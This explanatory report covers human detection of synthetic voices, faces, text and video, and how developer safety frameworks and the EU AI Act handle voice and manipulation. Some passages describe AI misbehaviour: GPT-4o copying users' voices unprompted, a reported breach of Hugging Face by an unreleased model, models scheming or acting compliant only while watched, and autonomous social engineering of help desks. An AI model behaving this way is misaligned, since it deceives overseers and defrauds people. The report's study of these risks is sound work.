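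Some banks still seem to use voiceprints to identify customers. A 2026 decision by Webb, of Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, links to a "Voice ID security" section on the website of the bank first direct. One reason is convenience, since the customer is already on the telephone. A voiceprint also stops a thief who has the customer's account number but no recording of the customer. It helps somewhat when combined with other checks, but if a bank relies on it alone before a large transfer, anyone with a short recording of the customer and a few dollars for voice cloning could get into the account.

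CaraComp lists replacements that do not depend on how anyone sounds: calls back to the customer, confirmation in the bank's app, delays and a second approver for large transfers. Bankers told American Banker that they were working on stepped-up verification. Italian banks explain in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026) how they try to keep callers with cloned voices out of accounts.

Regulators have focused on restricting calls and labelling synthetic content. In February 2024, less than three weeks after the robocall, the FCC confirmed that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. India strengthened its rules on labelling and tracing synthetic content in 2026. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, sees a "gaping hole" in the European Union's AI Act where rules on identity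 verification ought to be. Labels do little against fraudsters, who will not apply them. India's system for reporting financial fraud targets payments instead. By Seth's figures, it had helped save more than 111 billion rupees across all types of fraud by the end of June 2026.

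## The same kind of test for faces, video, text and music

Voice clones came close to passing for human only in late 2024, so there has been little time to observe the consequences. Synthetic portraits reached that point at least two years earlier. Experiments on other media can show how stable people's inability to detect synthetic content is once it appears, and whether anything measurable followed.

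### A review of 56 papers

A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues combines the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with an interval from 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
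| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |

Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance level in all four media because every interval includes 50%. But the audio interval also includes 80%, so the eight audio results cannot show whether listeners perform at chance or quite well. If any accuracy between 40% and 60% (a d′ of roughly −0.5 to 0.5) counted as practically chance, none of the four intervals would fit inside that range.

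The intervals are wide despite the large number of participants because results vary between studies, which used different fakes and asked different questions. For this reason, Somoray, Miller and Holmes chose not to average the results of the 40 studies they reviewed in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (2025).

Many of the fakes in these studies are also old. Somoray and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2023 and found that nearly all the images and videos were face swaps or lip-synced clips, often from collections published in 2019 and 2020. Diel and colleagues searched only up to October 2024, so their 62% for audio is weak evidence of how well people detect current voice clones.

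They also report an odds ratio of 0.64, which they translate into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, worse than guessing. That conversion is right for odds of 0.64 to 1, but an odds ratio compares two sets of odds. If this one compares correct answers on fakes with correct answers on real items, people who are right about 60% of real items would be right about 49% of fakes. That would mean people lean towards answering "real", a much less alarming finding.

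A later meta-analysis of face studies reached the opposite conclusion from almost the same average accuracy. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, and they concluded that people do better than chance. People judged real faces more accurately than fake ones.

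### Faces that look more human than real ones

*AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) reports a well-known experiment with faces made by a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one neural network generates images and another classifies images as real or generated. The first is trained until the second can no longer tell the difference. The study matched 400 GAN faces with 400 real ones by age, gender, race and general appearance. 315 people saw faces one at a time and were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who learned about common flaws beforehand and received feedback after every face, were right 59.0% of the time.

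Results differed by the race of the face when *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data behind the 48.2% figure, which had suggested that people were guessing. Viewers judged 69.5% of the White synthetic faces to be human, against 52.2% of the White real ones. For other faces, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%. In a new experiment with the same White faces, 124 White Americans judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human.

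The d′ for White faces was −0.59 in the original data and −0.49 in the new experiment, so viewers saw a difference but tended to mistake which faces were real. An unbiased viewer who reversed every answer would have been right about 60% of the time, about as often as the people Nightingale and Farid trained.

Miller and colleagues attribute the effect to how GANs learn. About 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2, the GAN in this study, were White, and GANs tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training data. Its White faces may therefore look unusually average, and viewers take familiar-looking faces with average proportions for real people. The viewers who mistook the largest number of synthetic faces for human were also the most confident. Lavan and colleagues looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it on average.

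Newer generators have not always been harder to detect. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 young adults 20 real faces and 20 made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. Each face appeared for only 2.75 seconds. Viewers judged 74% of the real faces and 43% of the synthetic ones to be real, and the average d′ was 0.85. By this measure, people became better at spotting synthetic faces after 2022.

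The generator probably explains this. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, viewers identified only 20% of the faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic and accepted 62% of the real ones, a d′ of about −0.5. A crossing established with StyleGAN2 therefore applies only to StyleGAN2, and a forecaster who treated it as permanent for all synthetic faces would have been wrong about Firefly.

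### Text and the Turing test

In a Turing test, the judge can question the party being judged. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes in full the experiments in which judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time. In these experiments, 126 students and 158 online workers played 1,023 games. A typical game lasted about four minutes and contained eight messages.

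GPT-4.5 won this often only when instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With minimal instructions, it won 36% of its games. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% with the persona and 38% without it.

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Careless judges could produce such a result, so the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, which shows that the judges could catch a poor imitation. The rule is still weak for close results. Llama passed after winning 45% of its games with student judges, although that result is compatible with students picking the real person more than 60% of the time.

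Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 replacing the discontinued GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% and Llama 56%. Among online workers, Llama had won 65% of the shorter games with the same persona, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but a drop of this size could be chance. In the short games, odd tactics such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions helped judges most, but few judges tried them, and most made small talk.

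Text crossed the threshold in stages. According to *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players of an earlier online game had two-minute chats with a person or a chatbot, and identified 60% of the chatbots. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges talked to one partner for five minutes. They called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.34, so the paper's title is too strong. Jones and Bergen posted the GPT-4.5 result in March 2025.

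There is less evidence from languages other than English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a language model. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model passed by the criterion the researchers had registered in advance, but with so few games the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 37% to 66%.

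### Video

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues measured how much the face, voice and words in a video each help people detect a fake. They showed 501 people 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, and randomly chose whether each appeared as a transcript, an audio recording or a video.

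| Form of the speech | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% |
| Silent video | 64% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% |
| Audio | 81% |
| Video with audio | 86% |

People relied much more on how the presidents spoke than on what they said. In a public version of the experiment, 41,313 visitors scored 43% on transcripts and 83% on video with audio.

In another experiment, with 302 people, Groh and colleagues improved the fakes using the best algorithms of 2023. Viewers caught 83% of the fakes when a voice actor spoke the words and 72% when a text-to-speech system did. At least in these videos, the synthetic voice imitated the president more convincingly than the voice actor did.

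These fakes altered real footage, whereas current generators create the whole scene. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. In November 2025 they showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, nine real and nine synthetic. The real and synthetic clips covered the same topics, but no viewer saw both versions of a topic. Accuracy was 62.5% and average d′ was 0.66, with almost no bias toward judging clips real or synthetic.

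The participants predicted that they would get 62% right, almost exactly what they achieved, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgments were more likely to call videos human-made and more willing to share them.

*DF26*, subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore" (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), appears to show that detection rates have since fallen sharply. Viewers watched silent five-second clips of one person speaking in public, with fakes from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They identified 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other collections.

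Yet the same viewers recognised 76.0% of the real clips. A guesser who recognised 76% of the real clips would catch only 24% of the fakes. The viewers' actual rates on real and fake clips imply a d′ of about 0.77, slightly higher than in Xue and colleagues' experiment. They leaned towards answering "real" but could still tell real clips from fakes. These fakes were clearly harder to detect than those in the older collections, where d′ would be between about 1.2 and 1.4 if accuracy on real clips were similar.

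Viewers' accuracy also depends on the subject of the video. Runway, which develops video generators, tested its Gen-4.5 model and reported 57.1% accuracy overall. Accuracy was 58% to 65% for videos showing faces, hands or human actions, but only 45% to 47% for those showing animals or architecture. Runway has an interest in reporting that its videos are hard to detect, but the pattern is plausible because people know in great detail how other people move.

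### The order of crossing

Portraits were the first synthetic media that people detected at or near chance in tests, followed by voices and text within a few months of each other. Video has not yet reached that point.

| Medium | Date of result | Material | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 2022 | StyleGAN2 photographs | −0.59 for White faces, about 0 for others |
| Voice clones | October 2024 | one clean read sentence | 0.10 and 0.13 |
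| Text | March 2025 | five-minute chats, GPT-4.5 with a persona | about −0.9 |
| Video | 2026 | silent five-second clips of speakers | about 0.77 |

This order depends partly on when each medium was tested. StyleGAN2 dates from 2020, so its faces may have passed for real two years before anyone published the result. The voice entry also depends on the favourable material in the London experiment. When Ivory and colleagues played those recordings to their 172 participants, average d′ was 0.20, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 0.26. That interval falls within an equivalence bound of 0.3 but not one of 0.2.

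None of these experiments used songs, and Diel and colleagues' review has no separate category for music, so music cannot be placed in the order. The surveys' song milestone required an imitation of a particular artist, which is harder than producing an anonymous song that sounds human. A fair test would also have to define a human song. Many human recordings already contain corrected pitch, programmed drums and electronic instruments, so a listener may correctly hear machine-made sounds but wrongly conclude that software wrote the song. Researchers should state whether the software generated the whole song, only the singing or only the backing.

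### Misuse, rules and trust after the crossing

Synthetic portraits crossed the threshold first, so any effect on misuse should be easiest to find there. But a well-known case came before the experiment. Nightingale and Farid describe how, ahead of the 2020 US election, a 17-year-old invented a candidate for Congress and gave him a portrait from a website of GAN faces. Twitter verified the candidate's account. The portrait was convenient but hardly essential, because the student could have copied a stranger's photograph. The main advantage of a synthetic face over a copied photograph is that nobody can trace it to a real person.

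Misuse of video also began before the technology was ready. Nightingale and Farid describe a fairly crude video in which President Zelenskyy of Ukraine seemed to admit defeat and urge his troops to surrender. People quickly exposed it. The New Hampshire robocall fits the same pattern, and American regulators acted within weeks of it, without waiting for a listening test to show that people could no longer detect synthetic speech.

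The viewers in Ivory and colleagues' experiment leaned towards "real" even though they knew that some faces were synthetic, which suggests that they had not stopped trusting faces. But a short online test is a poor measure of what people believe when they read the news. Nightingale and Farid worry about the "liar's dividend", the chance for a guilty person to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. This could grow long before detection fails, because it requires only that the public thinks a perfect fake is possible.

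None of these studies measured fraud, legislation or trust before and after people lost the ability to tell synthetic media from real. To find an effect, researchers would need something like monthly counts of fake accounts with synthetic portraits, collected by the same method since about 2018. Without such data, the history of faces gives little support to the idea that harm jumps when people can no longer tell, but it doesn't show that losing this ability was harmless either.

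### Why one threshold for all media would mislead

Unlike a photograph, a chatbot or a caller has to answer questions, but this interaction does not always protect people from being fooled. Chatbots passed as human in text, while the voice systems tested by Li and colleagues failed to do so in speech. A single threshold for "conversation" would therefore have classed the same technology as both safe and dangerous in 2025, depending on whether it was tested in speech or text.

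Longer samples help people detect some kinds of AI output more than others. In a Berkeley study, longer clips helped listeners catch voice clones. Tripling the length of a text conversation, however, helped judges little if at all. Five seconds of video may be enough to judge whether a face is real, but not to notice that a person's clothes change halfway through a speech.

Shared background seems to help people tell a human from a machine. Jones and Bergen's students did better than the online workers against every system, perhaps because they could ask about campus life and current slang. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students 69% of the time.

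Context matters because a fake must survive every source of evidence available to the viewer. If sight and sound provide independent evidence and the viewer makes good use of both, then

combined d′ = √(d′ for sight² + d′ for sound²).

Groh and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the formula. An unbiased viewer who is right 64% of the time on silent video has a d′ of about 0.72, and 81% on audio corresponds to about 1.76. The formula gives a d′ of 1.90 for the two together, or 83% accuracy, compared with the 86% observed. The difference may arise because people who both see and hear the speaker can also notice when the lips do not match the voice.

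If a very good voice clone, with a d′ of 0.20, were added to one of the DF26 videos, with a d′ of 0.77, the combined d′ would be 0.80, and an unbiased viewer would be right about 66% of the time. A listener who heard the same clone on the telephone would be right 54% of the time. A threshold based on video would therefore fail to reflect a danger that already exists on the telephone, and one based on voices would overstate the danger in a video call.

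Detection software does better than people on some kinds of synthetic media and worse on others. The University of Florida (2026) reports that programs were up to 97% accurate on synthetic portraits, where people did no better than chance. On fake videos, the programs fell to chance and people did better. For speech, Li and colleagues had nine AI models judge the conversations that people had judged in their game, and the models were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people.

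Skill at spotting fakes also does not carry over reliably from one medium to another. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, a person's score on faces explained only about 2% of the variation in scores on voices. People had some sense of when they were right about a face, but their confidence about voices was slightly misleading. A bank would therefore gain almost nothing by choosing telephone staff for their skill at spotting fake faces, and it could not rely on their confidence to decide which callers to check.

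## Voice and manipulation in developers' safety frameworks and the law

OpenAI and Google both publish capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, but neither has one for how hard its synthetic speech is to detect. Developers have held back voice cloning systems because the voices sounded realistic, but without deciding in advance what level of realism would be too high. Their thresholds for deception concern changes in people's beliefs or a model's ability to escape control. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a perceptual threshold, requiring disclosure that a recording is artificial if it would falsely appear authentic.

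### Voices that developers kept back

OpenAI developed a voice cloning model called Voice Engine in late 2022. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the model could imitate a speaker from a single 15-second sample, and that it would preview the model but not release it widely. It mentioned the risks of imitation in an election year. OpenAI had already been using the model for a narrower purpose, ChatGPT's Voice Mode, since September 2023, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*.

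A small group of partners could clone voices if they got the speaker's informed consent, told their audience that the voice was AI-generated, and did not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI added a watermark, a signal used to trace the audio's origin, and monitored how partners used the model. For any wide release, it recommended checking that the original speaker had knowingly taken part and keeping a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Such a list might have stopped the New Hampshire recording of two months earlier. The consent check might also protect a private person whose voice a fraudster wants to use on their relatives, which the list would not.

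OpenAI reported no listening test, and none of its conditions depended on how many people a cloned voice would fool. So an outsider could not have predicted the decision from a test score, or checked later whether the reason for it still applied.

In 2024, Microsoft claimed human parity for VALL-E 2 but said it had no plans to put the system into a product or open it to the public, because someone could use it to fool voice identification or impersonate a speaker. Microsoft had not released the original VALL-E either, though it had not claimed parity for that system. The ability to copy a particular person's voice therefore seems to have mattered more to the decision than whether the copy was perfect.

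Neither decision kept voice cloning from the public, because ElevenLabs was already selling it for a few dollars a month. OpenAI's restraint may have been less useful than its advice to other institutions to phase out voice-based authentication for bank accounts, whether or not OpenAI ever released Voice Engine.

### Two voice tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in 2024, takes in and produces speech directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety tests, covers unauthorised voices and spoken persuasion but gives no figure for how often listeners took the model for a human.

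During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices made with actors. It also added a classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and blocks the output if it doesn't match the preset one. In internal tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation. About 96% of its alarms were correct in English, and 95% in other languages. In ordinary use, where wrong voices are rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

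The classifier checks whether a voice is permitted. Even a poor imitation of the user breaks the rule, so a test with human listeners would add little.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness by surveying more than 3,800 people in US states with Senate races rated safe. Participants listened to an audio clip of GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them, and OpenAI measured how far their hypothetical party preferences shifted. The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips, which suggests that little of the effect lasted.

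OpenAI used thresholds it had registered in advance to rate the voice results as low risk, while written persuasion just reached medium. GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were not more persuasive than professional human writing overall, but they were in three of twelve comparisons.

The card's text gives no margins of error for the 78% and 65%, and the model is now more than two years old. The study also could not isolate the effect of the voice, because the human and AI speakers differed in what they said as well as how they sounded. A persuasive argument in a robotic voice could score the same as a weak one in a perfectly human-sounding voice.

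### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, persuasion was one of four risks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored "high" on any of them until safeguards had brought the score down to "medium". The top level for persuasion, "critical", described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, according to the definition quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Because the scale measured persuasion, a listening test could not have placed a model on it.

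OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. The version described in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
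- Nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale or cost.
- The harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify, but did not assess it against each criterion. Cloned voices would probably fail most of the criteria, which would keep synthetic speech off the list even if nobody could detect it. The route to harm is plausible, but the FBI's total for all reported internet crime in 2025 was far below hundreds of billions of dollars. Human mimics could already impersonate a president in 2021, though they could not cheaply impersonate a different private person on every call. Calling back on a known number prevents much of the damage. Researchers can measure realism, but a listening score doesn't closely track the potential for severe harm.

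OpenAI mainly argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company assigned these problems to its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. It also pointed to its work on standards and state laws for tracing where content comes from.

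Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that safety experts disagreed about the change. One good objection is that tracking a risk commits OpenAI to testing for it before release and publishing the results, while a misuse investigation starts only after misuse has begun. On the other hand, a threshold is of little use if no test can show when a model has crossed it. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but that definition is weak because it easily misses a harm made up of many small losses.

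Persuasion partly returned to OpenAI's frameworks in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

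Even so, no result in a manipulation test would trigger a safeguard, because OpenAI defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It describes its approach as exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release rather than test them beforehand. Fraud with cloned voices might not count in any case. If 200,000 victims each lost $5,000, the total would be $1 billion, but it is unclear whether 200,000 phone calls make up a single incident.

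Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and another appeared close to a critical level in cybersecurity. Concerns about hacking, rather than speech, prompted the revision.

### Google's threshold for changing minds

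In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its own safety framework. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

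If a model reaches the level, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before outside release. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model. But it calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially. When it weighs the remaining risk, it can also consider that rival models have the same ability with weaker safeguards.

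Google's threshold covers only changes in beliefs that happen over the course of interactions with the model. On a strict reading, this could include a conversation with a voice agent but not a recording, so a repeat of the New Hampshire robocall would fall outside the threshold, however many people it fooled.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (Helen King, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind measures AI models' ability to manipulate people. The nine studies included more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, exposed them to an AI model or to a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. They instructed some of the models to manipulate people. Participants made simulated investments in the finance studies and chose between dietary supplements in the health studies.

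The models were least effective on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. A score for how human a model's voice sounds is therefore likely to be an even worse guide to its influence over choices about investments or supplements. Helen King reports that models used manipulative tactics most often when told to. The team therefore measures how often a model attempts manipulation separately from how well the attempts work, which listening tests cannot do.

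Google DeepMind plans to study the effect of audio and video next. A useful experiment would deliver the same words as text, in an obviously synthetic voice and in a realistic one, and tell half the participants that the speaker is an AI. If the realistic voice were more persuasive than the obviously synthetic one only among people who had not been told, its advantage would come from passing for human. If it were more persuasive in both groups, people would be responding to the quality of the voice. The second result is plausible because listeners in the London experiment rated generic AI voices as more trustworthy than human ones, even though they could often tell the two apart.

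Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but set no threshold for persuasion, because the company considered the capability too poorly understood. Its thresholds concerned weapons and AI research. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

These frameworks also don't cover many of the companies that matter most for voice cloning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies. It does not list ElevenLabs, Cartesia or Play.ht, whose voices were used in the detection experiments. Even if all twelve policies had included a perceptual threshold, they would not have covered the product used to make the New Hampshire robocall.

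### What European law requires

The EU's Code of Practice helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. They must assess harmful manipulation along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The Code treats influence that people cannot reasonably detect as a particular concern, so people's ability to detect it is relevant to the assessment. But developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and OpenAI has not yet set a tier for manipulation. A company that makes only a small voice cloning model would probably not have these duties, because its model is neither general-purpose nor among the most capable.

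The Act's transparency rules require providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark that audio in a form that software can read. This duty applies no matter how artificial the audio sounds, so applying it doesn't require a listening test.

Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial. To count as a deepfake under the Act, content must resemble real people, places or events, and it must be something a person would mistake for authentic. The second condition is a perceptual test, but the definition does not specify which person, how much attention they are paying or how many people must be fooled.

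The standard is much easier to meet than indistinguishability. The mediocre clone in the Czech WhatsApp game would probably have met it, although most participants could pick it out once warned. A generic AI voice probably falls outside the definition, because it resembles nobody in particular.

A separate rule requires providers of voice agents to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In the London experiment, even warned listeners took 41% of generic AI voices for human, so a company that uses such a voice could hardly argue that it was obviously AI.

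As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these transparency duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. When listeners cannot tell a synthetic voice from a human one, the Act requires disclosure but does not stop a company from releasing its product. Criminals will ignore the duty, but regulators can enforce it against businesses and political campaigns that use cloned voices openly.

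### Deception by people and deception by AI systems

Identical synthetic phone calls can fall under different parts of a framework, depending on whether a person or the model decided to make them. OpenAI classes the risk as harmful manipulation if a political group uses a model to mislead voters. Fraudulent calls that a model made on its own initiative would fall under loss of control, which covers autonomous conduct that would count as theft or extortion if a human did it.

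Realistic speech lets a human deceiver impersonate somebody else. The deceiver already has the motive, chooses the victim and often writes the script, as Kramer did in New Hampshire. Consent checks, no-go lists and monitoring address this problem by limiting whose voice customers can copy and how they can use it.

When developers write about deception by AI systems themselves, they mostly mean deception of the developers. Google tracks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out it undermining human control. In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, deception ranges from narrow scenarios that require heavy prompting to evasion that monitoring cannot reliably detect. Apollo Research ran an early test of this kind on GPT-4o, checking, for example, whether the model could recognise that its aims differed from its developers' and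 act as they wished only while they were watching. The model did poorly, and Apollo Research thought it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

A realistic voice adds almost nothing to this type of deception, because the overseers read text, code and records of the model's actions. It becomes useful if a model has to get something from a person outside the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes, as a research category, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means tricking people into giving away access or information. A model could telephone a help desk for a new password, and would be more likely to get one if its voice passed for an employee's. GPT-4o answered speech in about a third of a second on average, close to human timing, but listeners easily recognised most of the voice systems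 of 2025 as machines.

A listening test can show how well a model would sound on such a call, but not whether it would make one on its own initiative. For example, when GPT-4o copied users' voices without permission, OpenAI treated it as a malfunction, though the same act by a person would look like preparation for fraud.

### Could a listening test trigger safeguards?

| Rule or decision | What counts | What follows | Use of a listening test |
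|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine and VALL-E 2 | developer's judgment of misuse | limited or no release | could make the decision repeatable |
| GPT-4o voice check | match with a preset voice | output blocked | none |
| OpenAI's persuasion risk, until April 2025 | change of opinion | no deployment at "high" | none on its own |
| OpenAI's manipulation risk, 2026 | no tiers set | monitoring after release | could show which voices to monitor |
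| Google's manipulation level | change of belief and behaviour, severe harm | safety case and review | could supplement persuasion tests |
| AI Act, deepfakes | false appearance of authenticity | disclosure, fines | direct evidence |

The strongest argument for a perceptual threshold is that it costs less to test. The London team tested clones with 50 listeners per experiment. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people about spoken persuasion, and Google DeepMind needed over 10,000 for its nine studies. Even a listening test with several hundred people and many more voices would be small by comparison, so developers could afford to run one for every new model.

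Outsiders could run a listening test too. Anyone can subscribe to a voice-cloning service, make clones and publish the recordings with both error rates. A persuasion test is harder to do independently because a public model may refuse instructions to manipulate people, and the result depends on the topic. Listening test results are also easy to explain to a legislator or a bank customer, at least if the explanation includes the type of voice and listener.

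However, a listening score stops being informative once listeners are guessing. Suppose one system can read a clean sentence convincingly, and a later one can also argue with a suspicious relative for ten minutes in the same voice. Listeners would have a d′ near zero on the sentence for both, although the later system is far more dangerous. Testers could move on to harder tasks such as live calls and familiar voices, but each new task needs its own equivalence bound, and the threshold would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

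The score also measures only part of what makes deception work. An audiobook narrator may be harmless even if nobody can tell it from a human. A chatbot that says it is a machine may still persuade someone to hand over their savings. OpenAI and Google were therefore right to test changes in opinion directly, even though their methods are expensive and still immature.

Listening tests could have the weaker role of ruling out danger. OpenAI uses some automated evaluations this way, treating a poor result as evidence that a model has not reached a threshold, but not treating a good result as proof that it has. Standard listening tests are unsuitable even for this because they warn participants about fakes. A suitable test would need unsuspecting listeners, which would make it slower, more expensive and harder to justify ethically.

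The other serious objection is that no developer controls when the threshold is crossed. If free software can produce a voice that people cannot tell from a real one, a company adds little safety by withholding its own. Google's framework takes this into account when assessing remaining risk. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards for a tracked risk if a rival releases an equally capable system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI's remain stricter than the rival's. If a perceptual threshold had the same exception, its restrictions on the first company to cross it would last a few months at most.

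This objection is much weaker against duties that don't require a company to withhold a product. It can check consent, watermark its audio and block the voices of politicians whatever its competitors sell. But these measures are worth having well before listeners lose the ability to tell synthetic speech from real speech, so a developer has little reason to wait for a listening test to adopt them.
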